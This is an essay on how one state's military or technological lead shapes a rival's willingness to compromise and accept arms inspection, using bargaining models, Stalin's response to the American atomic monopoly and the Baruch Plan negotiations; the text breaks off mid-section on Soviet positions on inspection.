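# How a military or technological lead affects rivals' willingness to negotiate arms verification

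## What a lead is and why it might change a rival's bargaining

The historian David Holloway argued in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the American atomic bomb made Soviet leaders after 1945 more careful to avoid war but less willing to compromise in negotiations. They thought concessions would make them look easy to intimidate.

Arms control, in which rival states agree to limit their weapons, is rare, and doing without it is expensive. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of world output. Most serious agreements also need a way to check that each side complies. A state that is ahead in weapons may expect its advantage to make a rival negotiate and open its bases to inspectors. Holloway's finding suggests that the advantage can have the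 opposite effect. But he drew it from one rivalry and one weapon, so whether it holds more widely is an open question.

### Force, compromise and inspection

A lead could change a rival's use of force, its willingness to compromise, and its willingness to be inspected, and these need not change together. Use of force includes attacks and also moves that a government knows may end in war. Willingness to compromise covers what a state will give up in talks, such as territory or a planned weapon. Willingness to be inspected covers only whether a state will let foreign inspectors in.

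Holloway's claim is about force and compromise, so whether a lead also makes a rival shut out inspectors needs separate evidence. A state can accept a limit but refuse inspectors, and it may refuse them even when it has nothing to hide. According to Coe and Vaynman, for example, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. It was therefore a mistake to read the obstruction as a refusal to disarm. Agreements also vary, with some requiring intrusive checks and others providing very little transparency. This contrast is central to Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to New Books Network's summary.

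Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. On-site inspection is verification by foreign inspectors on a state's own territory. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which it can use without entering the other country. They let a rival compromise without admitting inspectors. Most of the Cold War agreements that Coe and Vaynman examined covered only arms that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

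### Kinds of lead

A lead is an advantage in a weapon or technology that a rival cannot immediately match. The simplest kind is a monopoly, such as the one the United States had on atomic bombs until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. After that test, the United States still led in the number of weapons. Holloway gives the American stockpile as 369 weapons in 1950 and over 27,000 in 1962, while the Soviet stockpile grew from a handful to about 3,300. The absolute gap grew over those years but the ratio between the two stockpiles fell, so even with these counts, people can disagree about whether the American lead grew.

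A side has a lead in quality when its weapon design is better. The United States tested a ten-megaton hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and in November 1955 showed that it had mastered the full design. The last kind is an expected future lead, which neither side has yet but one or both think is coming. It can affect talks before any weapon exists.

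How much any of these leads helps in bargaining depends on what it would do in a war. A decisive weapon is one that would win a war by itself, and the people who planned to use the atomic bomb in its first years did not think it could do that. A committee of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Soviet planners thought much the same in 1950, as far as Holloway could tell from fragmentary records. So even a complete monopoly on a weapon can give less leverage than the word "monopoly" suggests.

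Parity is rough equality in the forces that matter to both sides, and it does not require equal stockpiles. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that some strategic arms agreements rest partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability, and that an artificial intelligence race may offer no comparable basis for restraint because it might end in a lasting monopoly. This argument concerns a future lead, so it holds only to the extent that such a lead is expected.

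### A bargaining example

Research on power and negotiation usually starts from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). Fearon asked why states ever fight when war destroys some of what they are fighting over and they could agree on the likely result beforehand.

Suppose two states must divide something worth 100. If they go to war, the winner takes all of it, but each state loses 10 from the fighting. If their chances of winning are even, each can expect 40 from a war (50 minus 10), so neither will accept less than 40 in a settlement. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each state between 40 and 60 to war. If one state then takes the lead with a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.8, it can expect 70 from a war, and the trailing state can expect only 10.

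| Beliefs about the leading state's chance of winning | Least the leading state will accept | Most the trailing state will give up | Splits both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put it at 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 40 to 60 |
| Both put it at 0.8 | 70 | 90 | 70 to 90 |
| Leading state 0.8, trailing state 0.5 | 70 | 60 | none |

In Fearon's notation, with the prize set at 1, the acceptable range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war to A and B. The lead changes *p*, which moves the range without narrowing it. The simple theory therefore predicts that the trailing state will concede more, but gives no reason to expect talks to fail more often.

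The result depends on three assumptions: there is some true chance of victory that both sides could in principle know, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the prize can be divided finely. In the last row of the table, the two sides disagree about the odds. The trailing state doubts that the lead exists or thinks it is worth little, so no division satisfies both sides. A state that keeps its new weapon secret risks this kind of disagreement.

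A lead can also increase what a state demands without changing the chance that its rival accepts, which matters a good deal for reading the historical record. In the model in Todd Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, one side makes a single demand that the other must accept or reject. If the leading state makes the demand and knows everything, it asks for 60 at even odds and 90 with its lead, and the rival accepts both times.

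Refusals can occur when the leading state doesn't know how much war would cost its rival. For example, war might cost the trailing state only 2, in which case it would give up no more than 82. The leading state can ask for 82 and be certain of agreement, or ask for 90 and risk a war worth 70 to it. Asking for 90 has the higher expected value if the chance of refusal is below 40 per cent. If that chance is 30 per cent, a rational leading state will ask for 90 and be refused three times in ten. Sechser also finds that greater power encourages riskier demands, because it raises the rival's expected costs and lowers the leading state's own.

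Failed talks alone are thus poor evidence that a lead has made a rival more stubborn, because the leading state may have asked for more. It may even have asked for something no government would grant. The introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War* attributes many failures of American pressure to demands so severe that conceding would have endangered the survival of the weaker state or its regime. To judge whether a trailing state has become less willing to compromise, one has to know what it refused and whether it would have accepted the same terms from an equal.

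### Why the trailing state may still refuse

A state that uses threats to make a rival give up a weapon or open its laboratories is practising compellence, the use of threats to make a rival do something or give something up. Deterrence asks the rival only to leave things as they are. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* reports that scholars widely believe compellence is harder than deterrence, and *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts compellence's historical success rate at 35 per cent. That rate cannot show whether a bigger lead helps, because states choose when to threaten and how much to ask. Not every arms proposal is a threat, but one from a much stronger state can feel like a threat.

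Any of four reasons could lead a trailing state to refuse terms that it should accept according to the simple example. Governments' public statements do little to show which reason applies. Fearon stresses that states gain by misrepresenting their strength and resolve, and a government that is playing for time can always claim to fear spies. Internal records are better evidence, and so are changes in a state's conduct when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

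**A trailing state may fear inviting further demands.** A concession may show the leading state that its rival gives way. Sechser's model shows how large the effect can be. In the example above, a trailing state for which war costs 10 would give up as much as 90 to settle a single dispute. If a second dispute might follow, worth half as much as the first in today's terms, the same state refuses any demand above 86, because refusing can make it look more willing to fight and so bring a smaller demand next time. This reason is the closest to Holloway's own explanation of Soviet conduct.

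If a trailing state fears that conceding will damage its reputation, it should hold out even over matters worth little in themselves, and its leaders should discuss among themselves how a concession would look. It should also give way when the leading state asks for less or offers side payments, since Sechser argues in *Goliath's Curse* that both can make up for the damage to its reputation. But leading states may have a similar fear. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes supporters of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow all worrying that eagerness to negotiate will lead the other side to expect gains in political disputes. Attributing the effect to a lead would therefore require evidence that the worry grows as the gap widens.

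**Expectation of catching up.** At odds of 0.8 to 0.2 the trailing state keeps between 10 and 30, and at even odds between 40 and 60. If it expects to catch up in a few years, a treaty that freezes forces today holds it to the worse terms. The trailing state also has reason to suspect the offer. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims in such talks (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have often pursued several at once. A proposal to stop building may be a sincere attempt to make war less likely and still lock in the proposer's lead.

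Timing is the best test of whether a trailing state is holding out because it expects to catch up. If it is, it should continue its own programme during talks, ask for exemptions for whatever it lacks, and become more willing to sign as the gap closes. What matters is when the trailing state itself expects to catch up, and the leading state may have a different forecast. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 came twenty months after Moscow's target date but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. A state that still refuses after it has stopped trying to catch up must have some other motive.

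An arms agreement has to reveal enough that cheating is likely to be detected, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a serious military advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. If no level of access meets both conditions, no agreement can last, even if both sides would be better off with one. A lead plausibly makes this worse, because a list of targets is most useful to a state that can destroy them. The trade-off can also arise without a lead. Britain resisted inspection between the world wars because it feared exposing its military weaknesses.

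A trailing state that fears inspections would expose its forces to attack can be expected to accept limits that others can check from outside but refuse to let inspectors in. It should object to inspections of particular places and to how much notice inspectors give, and these objections should soften once its forces could survive being exposed. A cheating state behaves in much the same way, so the two are hard to tell apart. Iraq's conduct made sense only after others learned what weapons it did and did not have, and no one learns that about most states.

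A rival may doubt that the leading state will keep its promises. A threat works only if it comes with an assurance that the target will not be punished if it complies. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, argues that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a state that would win a war has less to stop it from making further demands. This is a commitment problem, meaning that a state cannot make a believable promise when it will later gain by breaking it. In the paper's 2018 survey experiment, 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary dispute with China. Greater Chinese power had both effects, and a record of Chinese restraint made the assurances more credible. The respondents were members of the public in a very powerful country, so the result is only suggestive about the leaders of a trailing state.

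A government with this doubt can be expected to bargain hard over guarantees. Muammar al-Gadhafi repeatedly asked the United States for assurances that it would not press for regime change in Libya, and received them before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. The United States intervened against his regime in 2011. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to United Nations inspectors that his country had no guarantee against attack whether or not it complied. His complaint also shows how easily this doubt mixes with the fear of what inspectors would see.

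A trailing state's expectation that further demands will come whatever it does is easy to confuse with the fear that conceding will invite them. Cebul and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the state believes it can influence later demands. A state that thinks firmness now will discourage them is protecting its reputation, and enough compensation may win its consent. If it expects the demands regardless, it will see little value in compensation it could lose again, and will hold on to what it has until something binds the stronger side.

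## 1945–1949: how Stalin responded to the American atomic monopoly

President Harry Truman ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 mainly to force Japan to surrender. He also believed the bomb would help him deal with Joseph Stalin, though Holloway, who wrote a book on the Soviet bomb project, considers this a secondary motive. American leaders hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more willing to compromise over the postwar settlement, and some people in the West called it a "master card" for negotiations over Eastern Europe. But according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book, nobody devised a clear strategy for using it.

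The American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, came closest to an open threat. In *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, the historian Sergey Radchenko recounts that Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket unless Molotov stopped stalling. Radchenko calls this atomic blackmail, though it reads like a joke. Two months after the remark, Byrnes publicly denied that the United States was using the bomb as a diplomatic threat.

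The bomb also changed what Truman was prepared to concede. On 16 August 1945 Stalin asked him to accept a Soviet occupation on Hokkaido, Japan's northern island. Months earlier, the American War Department had considered letting Soviet troops occupy it. Truman refused two days later, and Radchenko attributes the refusal to the confidence Hiroshima had given him. The two governments may have failed to agree that autumn partly because the United States, now in the lead, was offering less.

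### The crash programme

Stalin saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny him gains in the Far East and let Washington dictate the postwar settlement. On 20 August 1945 he signed a decree setting up a Special Committee on the Atomic Bomb under Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief.

Soviet scientists had been working slowly on a bomb since 1942. In May 1945 Beria and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, some 200,000 of whom were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Stalin ordered this expansion even though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

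The Soviet Union therefore set out at once to end the American lead and, until it could, to stop Washington from gaining any political benefit from the bomb. Greater American frankness would probably not have changed this. Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's judgement that Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs in advance, because he feared their monopoly.

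### The London meeting

The Council of Foreign Ministers met in London on 11 September 1945 to prepare peace treaties with the European countries that had fought on Germany's side. Molotov spoke for the Soviet Union, and Stalin directed him from Moscow by cable, often more than once a day. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will* (Pechatnov 1999) contains long extracts from their correspondence. Since Stalin did not write these cables for foreign readers, they are better evidence of his reasons than anything Molotov said in the meetings.

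The ministers first clashed over Romania and Bulgaria. The United States and Britain refused to discuss treaties with either country until its pro-Soviet government became more broadly democratic. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania, and the next day he added that Moscow should not fear a meeting that ended without major decisions. Molotov also asked for a Soviet trusteeship over Tripolitania, part of Italy's colony in Libya, and for a real share in controlling occupied Japan, but he got neither.

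A dispute about procedure then halted the meeting. On the first day, Molotov had agreed that France and China could join the discussion of all the treaties. Stalin reprimanded him for this on 21 September. The allies had agreed at Potsdam that summer to restrict each treaty to the countries directly involved, and with France and China present, Byrnes could start to speak of majorities and minorities. The next day Molotov announced that he would discuss no more treaties until the council reversed its decision.

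Byrnes offered to accept the Soviet procedure if Moscow agreed to a wider peace conference, where the Western countries would probably have had more votes. Stalin refused on 27 September. He wrote that the allies were trying to break Molotov's will and that Molotov should show "complete adamancy" even if the Americans made some concessions to draw out larger ones. He added that Byrnes would be responsible if the meeting failed. The ministers went home in early October without a final communiqué.

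Byrnes later described the London meeting as a test of strength that showed the Soviet leaders they could not force the United States to accept their position. Stalin thought he had shown the Americans much the same thing about the Soviet Union.

### "Tenacity and steadfastness"

Stalin explained his approach on 9 December 1945 in a cable to Molotov and three other members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. By then Byrnes had proposed another meeting, in Moscow and without France and China, and pro-Soviet parties had won elections in Bulgaria and Yugoslavia. Stalin credited Soviet firmness with both results. With partners such as the United States and Britain, he wrote, "we cannot achieve anything serious if we begin to give in to intimidation". He told his colleagues to follow a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" at the Moscow meeting too.

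In *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, an American Experience interview, the historian Holloway attributes this policy to Stalin's belief that the Americans would take any concession as a sign that atomic diplomacy was working and would then ask for more. Stalin therefore thought the Soviet Union had to be even more difficult than before to show that the bomb had not intimidated it.

Holloway says the bomb had a dual effect on Soviet policy, causing both this stubbornness and greater caution about war. He adds that it gave Washington the confidence to take on commitments such as the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which founded NATO. He concludes that the bomb made relations between the two countries more tense than they would otherwise have been, though he does not say that they would have got on well without it.

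Stalin was not trying to break off relations either. In a telegram to Truman filed under the same date as the "tenacity" cable, Stalin (1945) wrote that he wanted the Moscow meeting to succeed and was ready to be completely frank in talking to Byrnes.

### Did the bomb make Stalin less willing to compromise?

Stalin does not mention the bomb in the passages of the December cable that Pechatnov quotes, which is the weakest point in the case. The intimidation he had in mind there was American pressure in general. He was also disciplining Molotov, whom he had just accused of courting popularity abroad by relaxing the censorship of foreign journalists. Pechatnov thinks that Stalin saw toughness as the best way to devalue the "atomic ace", but he quotes no cable in which Stalin says so. Historians have thus inferred the link between the bomb and Soviet firmness, mostly from timing and from how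 seriously Stalin took the bomb in private.

The inference is reasonable. Soviet diplomats tried to put atomic energy at the bottom of the agenda to look unconcerned, so their government had reason to say little about the bomb. Stalin may also have hidden some of his purposes from Molotov, as Pechatnov suggests he did in the dispute over procedure. Still, silence about the bomb in secret cables cannot count as evidence for the claim.

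Much of what Stalin refused to give up in London mattered to him for reasons other than the atomic bomb. He wanted friendly governments in Eastern Europe and would have let the meeting collapse to keep them. The Soviet request for a trusteeship dates from June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. Byrnes also proposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years, which Molotov wanted to pursue. Stalin was deeply suspicious of the offer, but his suspicions all concerned spheres of influence. He replied that the Americans wanted to distract Moscow from Japan, gain an equal say in Europe, devalue the Soviet Union's existing alliances there, and undercut future ones.

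Ideology may also have made Stalin harder to deal with. In a speech at the Bolshoi Theatre in February 1946, he said that wars were inevitable as long as imperialism existed. A leader who believed this had reason to distrust any Western offer, whether or not the United States had the bomb. But Stalin held the same beliefs when he made agreements with Roosevelt and Churchill during the war, so ideology alone cannot explain why he was harder to deal with in September 1945.

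Stalin's personality may partly explain his response. Molotov also knew about the bomb, but on 28 September he proposed making a deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan. Stalin wanted him to hold firm even if the Americans made concessions.

The best test is to compare September with December, because the American monopoly was equally complete in both months but the terms on offer had changed. At the Moscow meeting in December, the Western allies accepted small changes to the Romanian and Bulgarian governments, opened the way to recognising them, and agreed to an allied council for Japan. In return, the Soviet Union accepted a peace conference with a broader membership than it had wanted, after refusing Byrnes's conference proposal in September. It also agreed to a British, Canadian and American proposal for a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

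Stalin was therefore willing to make concessions during the monopoly if the other side moved first and he could present the overall result as a Soviet gain. This fits a fear that concessions would invite further demands, a fear that smaller demands or side payments can overcome. It also narrows Holloway's claim. The bomb may have made Stalin unwilling to be seen yielding to pressure but still willing to accept agreements he could call a success. The commission is weaker evidence of flexibility than it looks, because Moscow gave up little by agreeing to discuss atomic control, and the later talks failed.

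The American scholar Arnold Wolfers doubted that the bomb had directly caused the difficulties between the United States and the Soviet Union, but he thought it might have impeded American diplomacy. He wrote this in *The Atomic Bomb and Soviet-American Relations*, a chapter of *Atomic Power and World Order* by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), a restricted draft dated 15 February 1946 from the Yale Institute of International Studies. The group later published the work as *The Absolute Weapon*.

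Wolfers argued that the United States would not drop atomic bombs on the Soviet Union over democracy in Eastern Europe, and that Soviet leaders knew it. Because an atomic threat would not be credible, it could gain nothing, and even the suspicion of one could provoke more vigorous resistance. Wolfers wrote without access to Soviet records, so his essay cannot confirm what Stalin thought, but it does show that an observer could expect the monopoly to backfire without assuming anything unusual about Stalin.

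Radchenko and the historian Campbell Craig give the bomb itself a larger role. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of their book, they argue that atomic weapons were so dangerous that partial cooperation would protect no one, and that no two countries were less prepared for total cooperation than the United States and the Soviet Union. Truman was at first willing to consider working with Moscow, but found that it would be political suicide, especially once the public learned of Soviet atomic spies. In this account, a more pliable Stalin would not have been enough to secure an agreement, because Truman could not have delivered his side of it.

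The argument is persuasive about control of the bomb, where a little cheating could be disastrous. It is less persuasive about Romania and Japan, on which the United States and the Soviet Union reached partial agreements in December 1945.

Carnegie Quarterly reports that the hoped-for thaw did not follow the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, and that Holloway takes the secrecy and misleading Soviet statements around the test as signs that Stalin still felt insecure. The lack of a thaw counts against the idea that Stalin had been holding out only until he had a bomb of his own. He may still have been waiting to catch up, because one successful test left him far short of the American stockpile. But Holloway's reading suggests that ending a monopoly is not enough to make the trailing state feel safe.

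### How much the monopoly was worth

The United States had very few atomic weapons in the first years of its monopoly. Carnegie Quarterly puts the stockpile at nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. Moscow knew from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the American project, that the number was small.

American planners did not expect an easy victory. In December 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved an emergency war plan that incorporated their committee's May finding about attacks on seventy Soviet cities. As Holloway describes the plan, the Western allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe. They would try to keep Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union from the air, and then fight their way back onto the continent in campaigns like those of 1944–45.

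Stalin had said something similar in November 1945, when he told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars. He also thought the Americans had lost the will to fight. Radchenko accepts that Stalin may have been bluffing, but believes he valued the bomb more as the mark of a great power than as a weapon.

If Stalin meant what he told Gomułka, his firmness may have a simpler explanation than worry about his reputation, which is that he thought the bomb had changed little. Truman thought it had improved his bargaining position, and in the earlier bargaining example, such a disagreement could leave no settlement that both sides preferred to a fight. The two explanations are hard to separate in the record, because a leader who thinks a weapon is overrated and a leader who fears looking intimidated by it will both refuse to make concessions. The size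 of the Soviet programme suggests that Stalin did not think the bomb was worthless.

### Did the bomb make Stalin more careful about force?

Stalin first retreated within weeks of Hiroshima. Soviet forces planned to land on Hokkaido on 24 August 1945, but he cancelled the operation two days beforehand, after Truman's refusal. Radchenko argues that Stalin was protecting his gains from the Yalta conference, though the decision might look like caution about the atomic bomb. At Yalta in February 1945, the allies had promised him southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands, but not Hokkaido. Taking Hokkaido would have put those gains at risk, as Truman had just hinted by asking for an air base in the Kurils. Radchenko suspects that Truman wrongly concluded that Stalin would back off whenever the Americans pressed him.

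The Berlin crisis is harder to interpret. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. The American monopoly did not deter Stalin from starting a serious confrontation. But when the United States and Britain supplied the city by air, Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without driving the Western powers out. He had chosen a form of pressure that left his opponents to decide whether to fire first. Molotov said many years later that each side put pressure on the other in the Cold War, but that "you have to know the limits".

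In July 1948 Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, which Holloway calls the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in those years. The aircraft lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic weapons, but Truman meant them as a signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with such weapons if necessary. They cannot explain Soviet restraint at the start of the Berlin blockade, because they had not yet arrived. Fear of the bomb in general may explain it, as may fear of any new war only three years after the last one had devastated the western Soviet Union. Soviet conduct in Berlin is consistent with Holloway's claim, but it does not show which of these Stalin feared.

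Korea offers a clearer test, because Stalin changed his mind within a few months. On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the Politburo instructed the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, not to attack the South, saying that North Korea was not ready militarily or politically. On 30 January 1950, Stalin let Kim know that he was now willing to help.

Holloway thinks the Chinese revolution did more than the Soviet bomb to make Stalin bolder. When Kim Il Sung visited Moscow in the spring of 1950, Stalin told him that the Chinese communists, having won their civil war, could now give more attention to Korea. The nuclear balance had barely changed. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December, while the United States had hundreds of weapons by 1950.

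Radchenko gives a different reason, which also has little to do with the bomb. By January 1950 Stalin no longer cared about the Yalta settlement that had held him back over Hokkaido. "To hell with it!" he said that month. If Radchenko is right, Stalin's change of attitude toward Yalta explains both his caution in 1945 and his willingness to take a risk in 1950.

Neither account rules out an effect from the American lead. Kim's army would do the fighting in Korea, and Stalin still wanted to avoid what he called a "big war" with the United States. The bomb may have helped deter him from attacking American forces directly without stopping him from supporting an ally's attack.

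## 1946–1948: the dispute over inspection in the Baruch Plan

The twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the Soviet Union had accepted at the Moscow meeting of December 1945, began talks in June 1946 on how to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. The talks required the United States to say what it wanted in return for giving up its monopoly, and the Soviet Union to say whether it would let foreigners see its mines and laboratories.

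The United States and the Soviet Union had already bargained over how the Commission would work. The United States wanted it to proceed in stages, so that nobody would hand over atomic secrets before safeguards existed. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, Moscow agreed mainly in exchange for a close link between the Commission and the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1946 the two sides argued mostly about the veto and the order of the stages.

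American officials also disagreed about how strict the stages should be. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, proposed that countries first share basic science and then admit United Nations inspectors. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. In December a State Department committee softened this by allowing one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Byrnes accepted the cooperative approach after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in talks with Moscow. But he left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow, which upset Truman, and Byrnes later had to put them back.

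### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, March 1946

Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to work out an American position. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee's technical consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 concluded that inspection could not work by itself. A uranium mine or a reactor looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run all dangerous facilities, including the mines and the plants that made bomb material. A country that ran its own uranium mine would then be breaking the agreement whatever it meant to do with the ore. Countries could still operate research reactors and power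 stations under licence, using "denatured" fuel that the report expected to be hard to turn into weapons. It was wrong about denaturing, but the idea allowed the plan to keep inspection to a minimum.

They also wanted the Authority to spread its plants among several countries, so that no single state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

The consultants preferred not to write a timetable for American disarmament. They accepted that it would have to happen in steps, but thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan. Acheson's committee insisted on a timetable. Bush argued that the United States was demobilising quickly while the Soviet Union kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the building of the bomb, wanted the stages spelled out to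 show where Americans would stand if someone double-crossed them.

In the final version, the Authority would begin by surveying and taking control of raw materials. Acheson's covering letter left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

The consultants said nothing about punishment or the veto, which they considered political questions. They saw their plan as a warning system. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants would need about a year to produce enough bombs to be a serious threat, and other countries could go to war against it in that time.

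### The Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal, and he changed their plan in ways that made it harder for Moscow to accept.

Under Baruch's version, the Authority would own or manage only the activities that threatened world security, and would license and inspect the rest. After mining interests objected to international ownership, Baruch left most mining in national or private hands under the Authority's "dominion". The plan therefore relied more on inspectors, who would need free entry to every country. Acheson had warned Baruch's team that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard.

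Baruch promised that bomb-making would stop and the United States would dispose of its existing bombs once the control system was working. Neither he nor the later American memoranda specified when that would be. Truman wrote to him in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

Baruch's largest change to the original plan was to add swift penalties for violators, possibly including war, that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He thought the original plan gave only three months to a year of warning, too little for a long debate. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants all opposed penalties.

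Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that abolishing the veto would achieve nothing, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could fight it whatever the Security Council decided. The United States had itself supported the veto in the negotiations over the United Nations Charter, because it would not let an international body send American troops into action without its consent.

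### The Gromyko plan, 19 June 1946

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed that countries first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any, so this was a demand for American disarmament. A committee would work out afterwards how to check compliance.

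Gromyko did not offer the proposed authority any mines or plants, and he named no inspectors. His proposal left each country to punish violations under its own laws and kept the Security Council veto. In July he told a committee of the Commission that the inspection Baruch wanted was incompatible with national sovereignty, and that the only real method of control was cooperation among United Nations members. The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific, that month. Wu thinks the tests may have made American promises to disarm less believable.

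### What each side would hold if the process stopped

The argument over sequence was about what would happen if one side walked out halfway. The table works this through for both proposals.

| Where the process stops | What the United States would hold | What the Soviet Union would hold |
|---|---|---|
| American order, after the survey of raw materials | Its bombs, its plants, and new information about Soviet uranium | Some scientific information, and a bomb programme that was easier to find |
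| American order, after the Authority takes over the plants but before the bombs go | Its existing bombs and its experience of making them | No bombs and no national bomb programme |
| American order, after the bombs go | No bombs, but the experience to rebuild sooner | No bombs and little experience |
| Soviet order, after the ban but before any inspection | No bombs, a much smaller army, and the plants and experience to start again | A large army, and a bomb programme that nobody could check |

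Under the American order of steps, the Soviet Union would give up more than the United States until the last one, and its position would be worst just before that step. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with Wallace on this point, and call the early survey a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could stop after it and lose little.

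The Soviet plan to ban the weapons first and agree on control later would have put the risk on the United States. Soviet negotiators conceded that a ban might not lead to a second agreement on control. But even a complete ban would have left the Americans able to rebuild. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an amendment calling for the destruction of all finished and unfinished bombs, but the Commission could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The American representative replied that control of the nuclear fuel inside the bombs was what mattered. The Soviet side agreed that nobody should destroy the fuel, but would not discuss controlling it separately from destroying the weapons.

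The American monopoly made it hard to design a fair sequence of disarmament steps. Two countries with similar stockpiles can each scrap some weapons at every step, so neither is much worse off if the other leaves. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bombs to scrap. It could offer information and access, but it could not take these back if the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe accordingly list parity in both nuclear and conventional forces among the very different circumstances in which the two countries might have found a bargain.

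The Soviet Union had a lead of its own, in conventional forces. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who worked on these negotiations, later wrote that the United States had demobilised so far by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance of the Baruch Plan would have left it "naked". If he was right, the United States had reason to be relieved that the Soviet Union did not accept.

### What inspectors would have seen

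Inspection also carried a military risk for the Soviet Union at every stage. American planners in the late 1940s had great trouble choosing targets for an air attack because they knew so little about the country. Inspectors looking for uranium mines and laboratories would have found many of the places that planners would want to bomb first. Some Americans openly discussed such an attack. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The transparency-security trade-off was severe because only the inspecting side had atomic bombs.

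Soviet leaders also had political reasons to refuse. While Acheson's committee was working, one member, John McCloy, suggested that the plan might be a way to change Russia's closed society. Acheson discouraged the idea, but a government that depended on secrecy could reach the same conclusion on its own. It might then have kept inspectors out even if it had not feared an attack.

Serious talks on control carried a risk for the United States too, because they could show the Soviet Union how small the American lead in usable weapons was. A military plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. However, the spy Klaus Fuchs had already told the Soviets how small the lead was.

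### Did Moscow move on inspection?

In the autumn of 1946 the Soviet Union began to speak in favour of inspection. Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) describes the documents behind this change.

Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria on 12 October to complain that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense." He said its position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. Skobeltsyn distrusted the American plan himself and was asking for a better way to oppose it. He thought any international control body would probably be American in practice.

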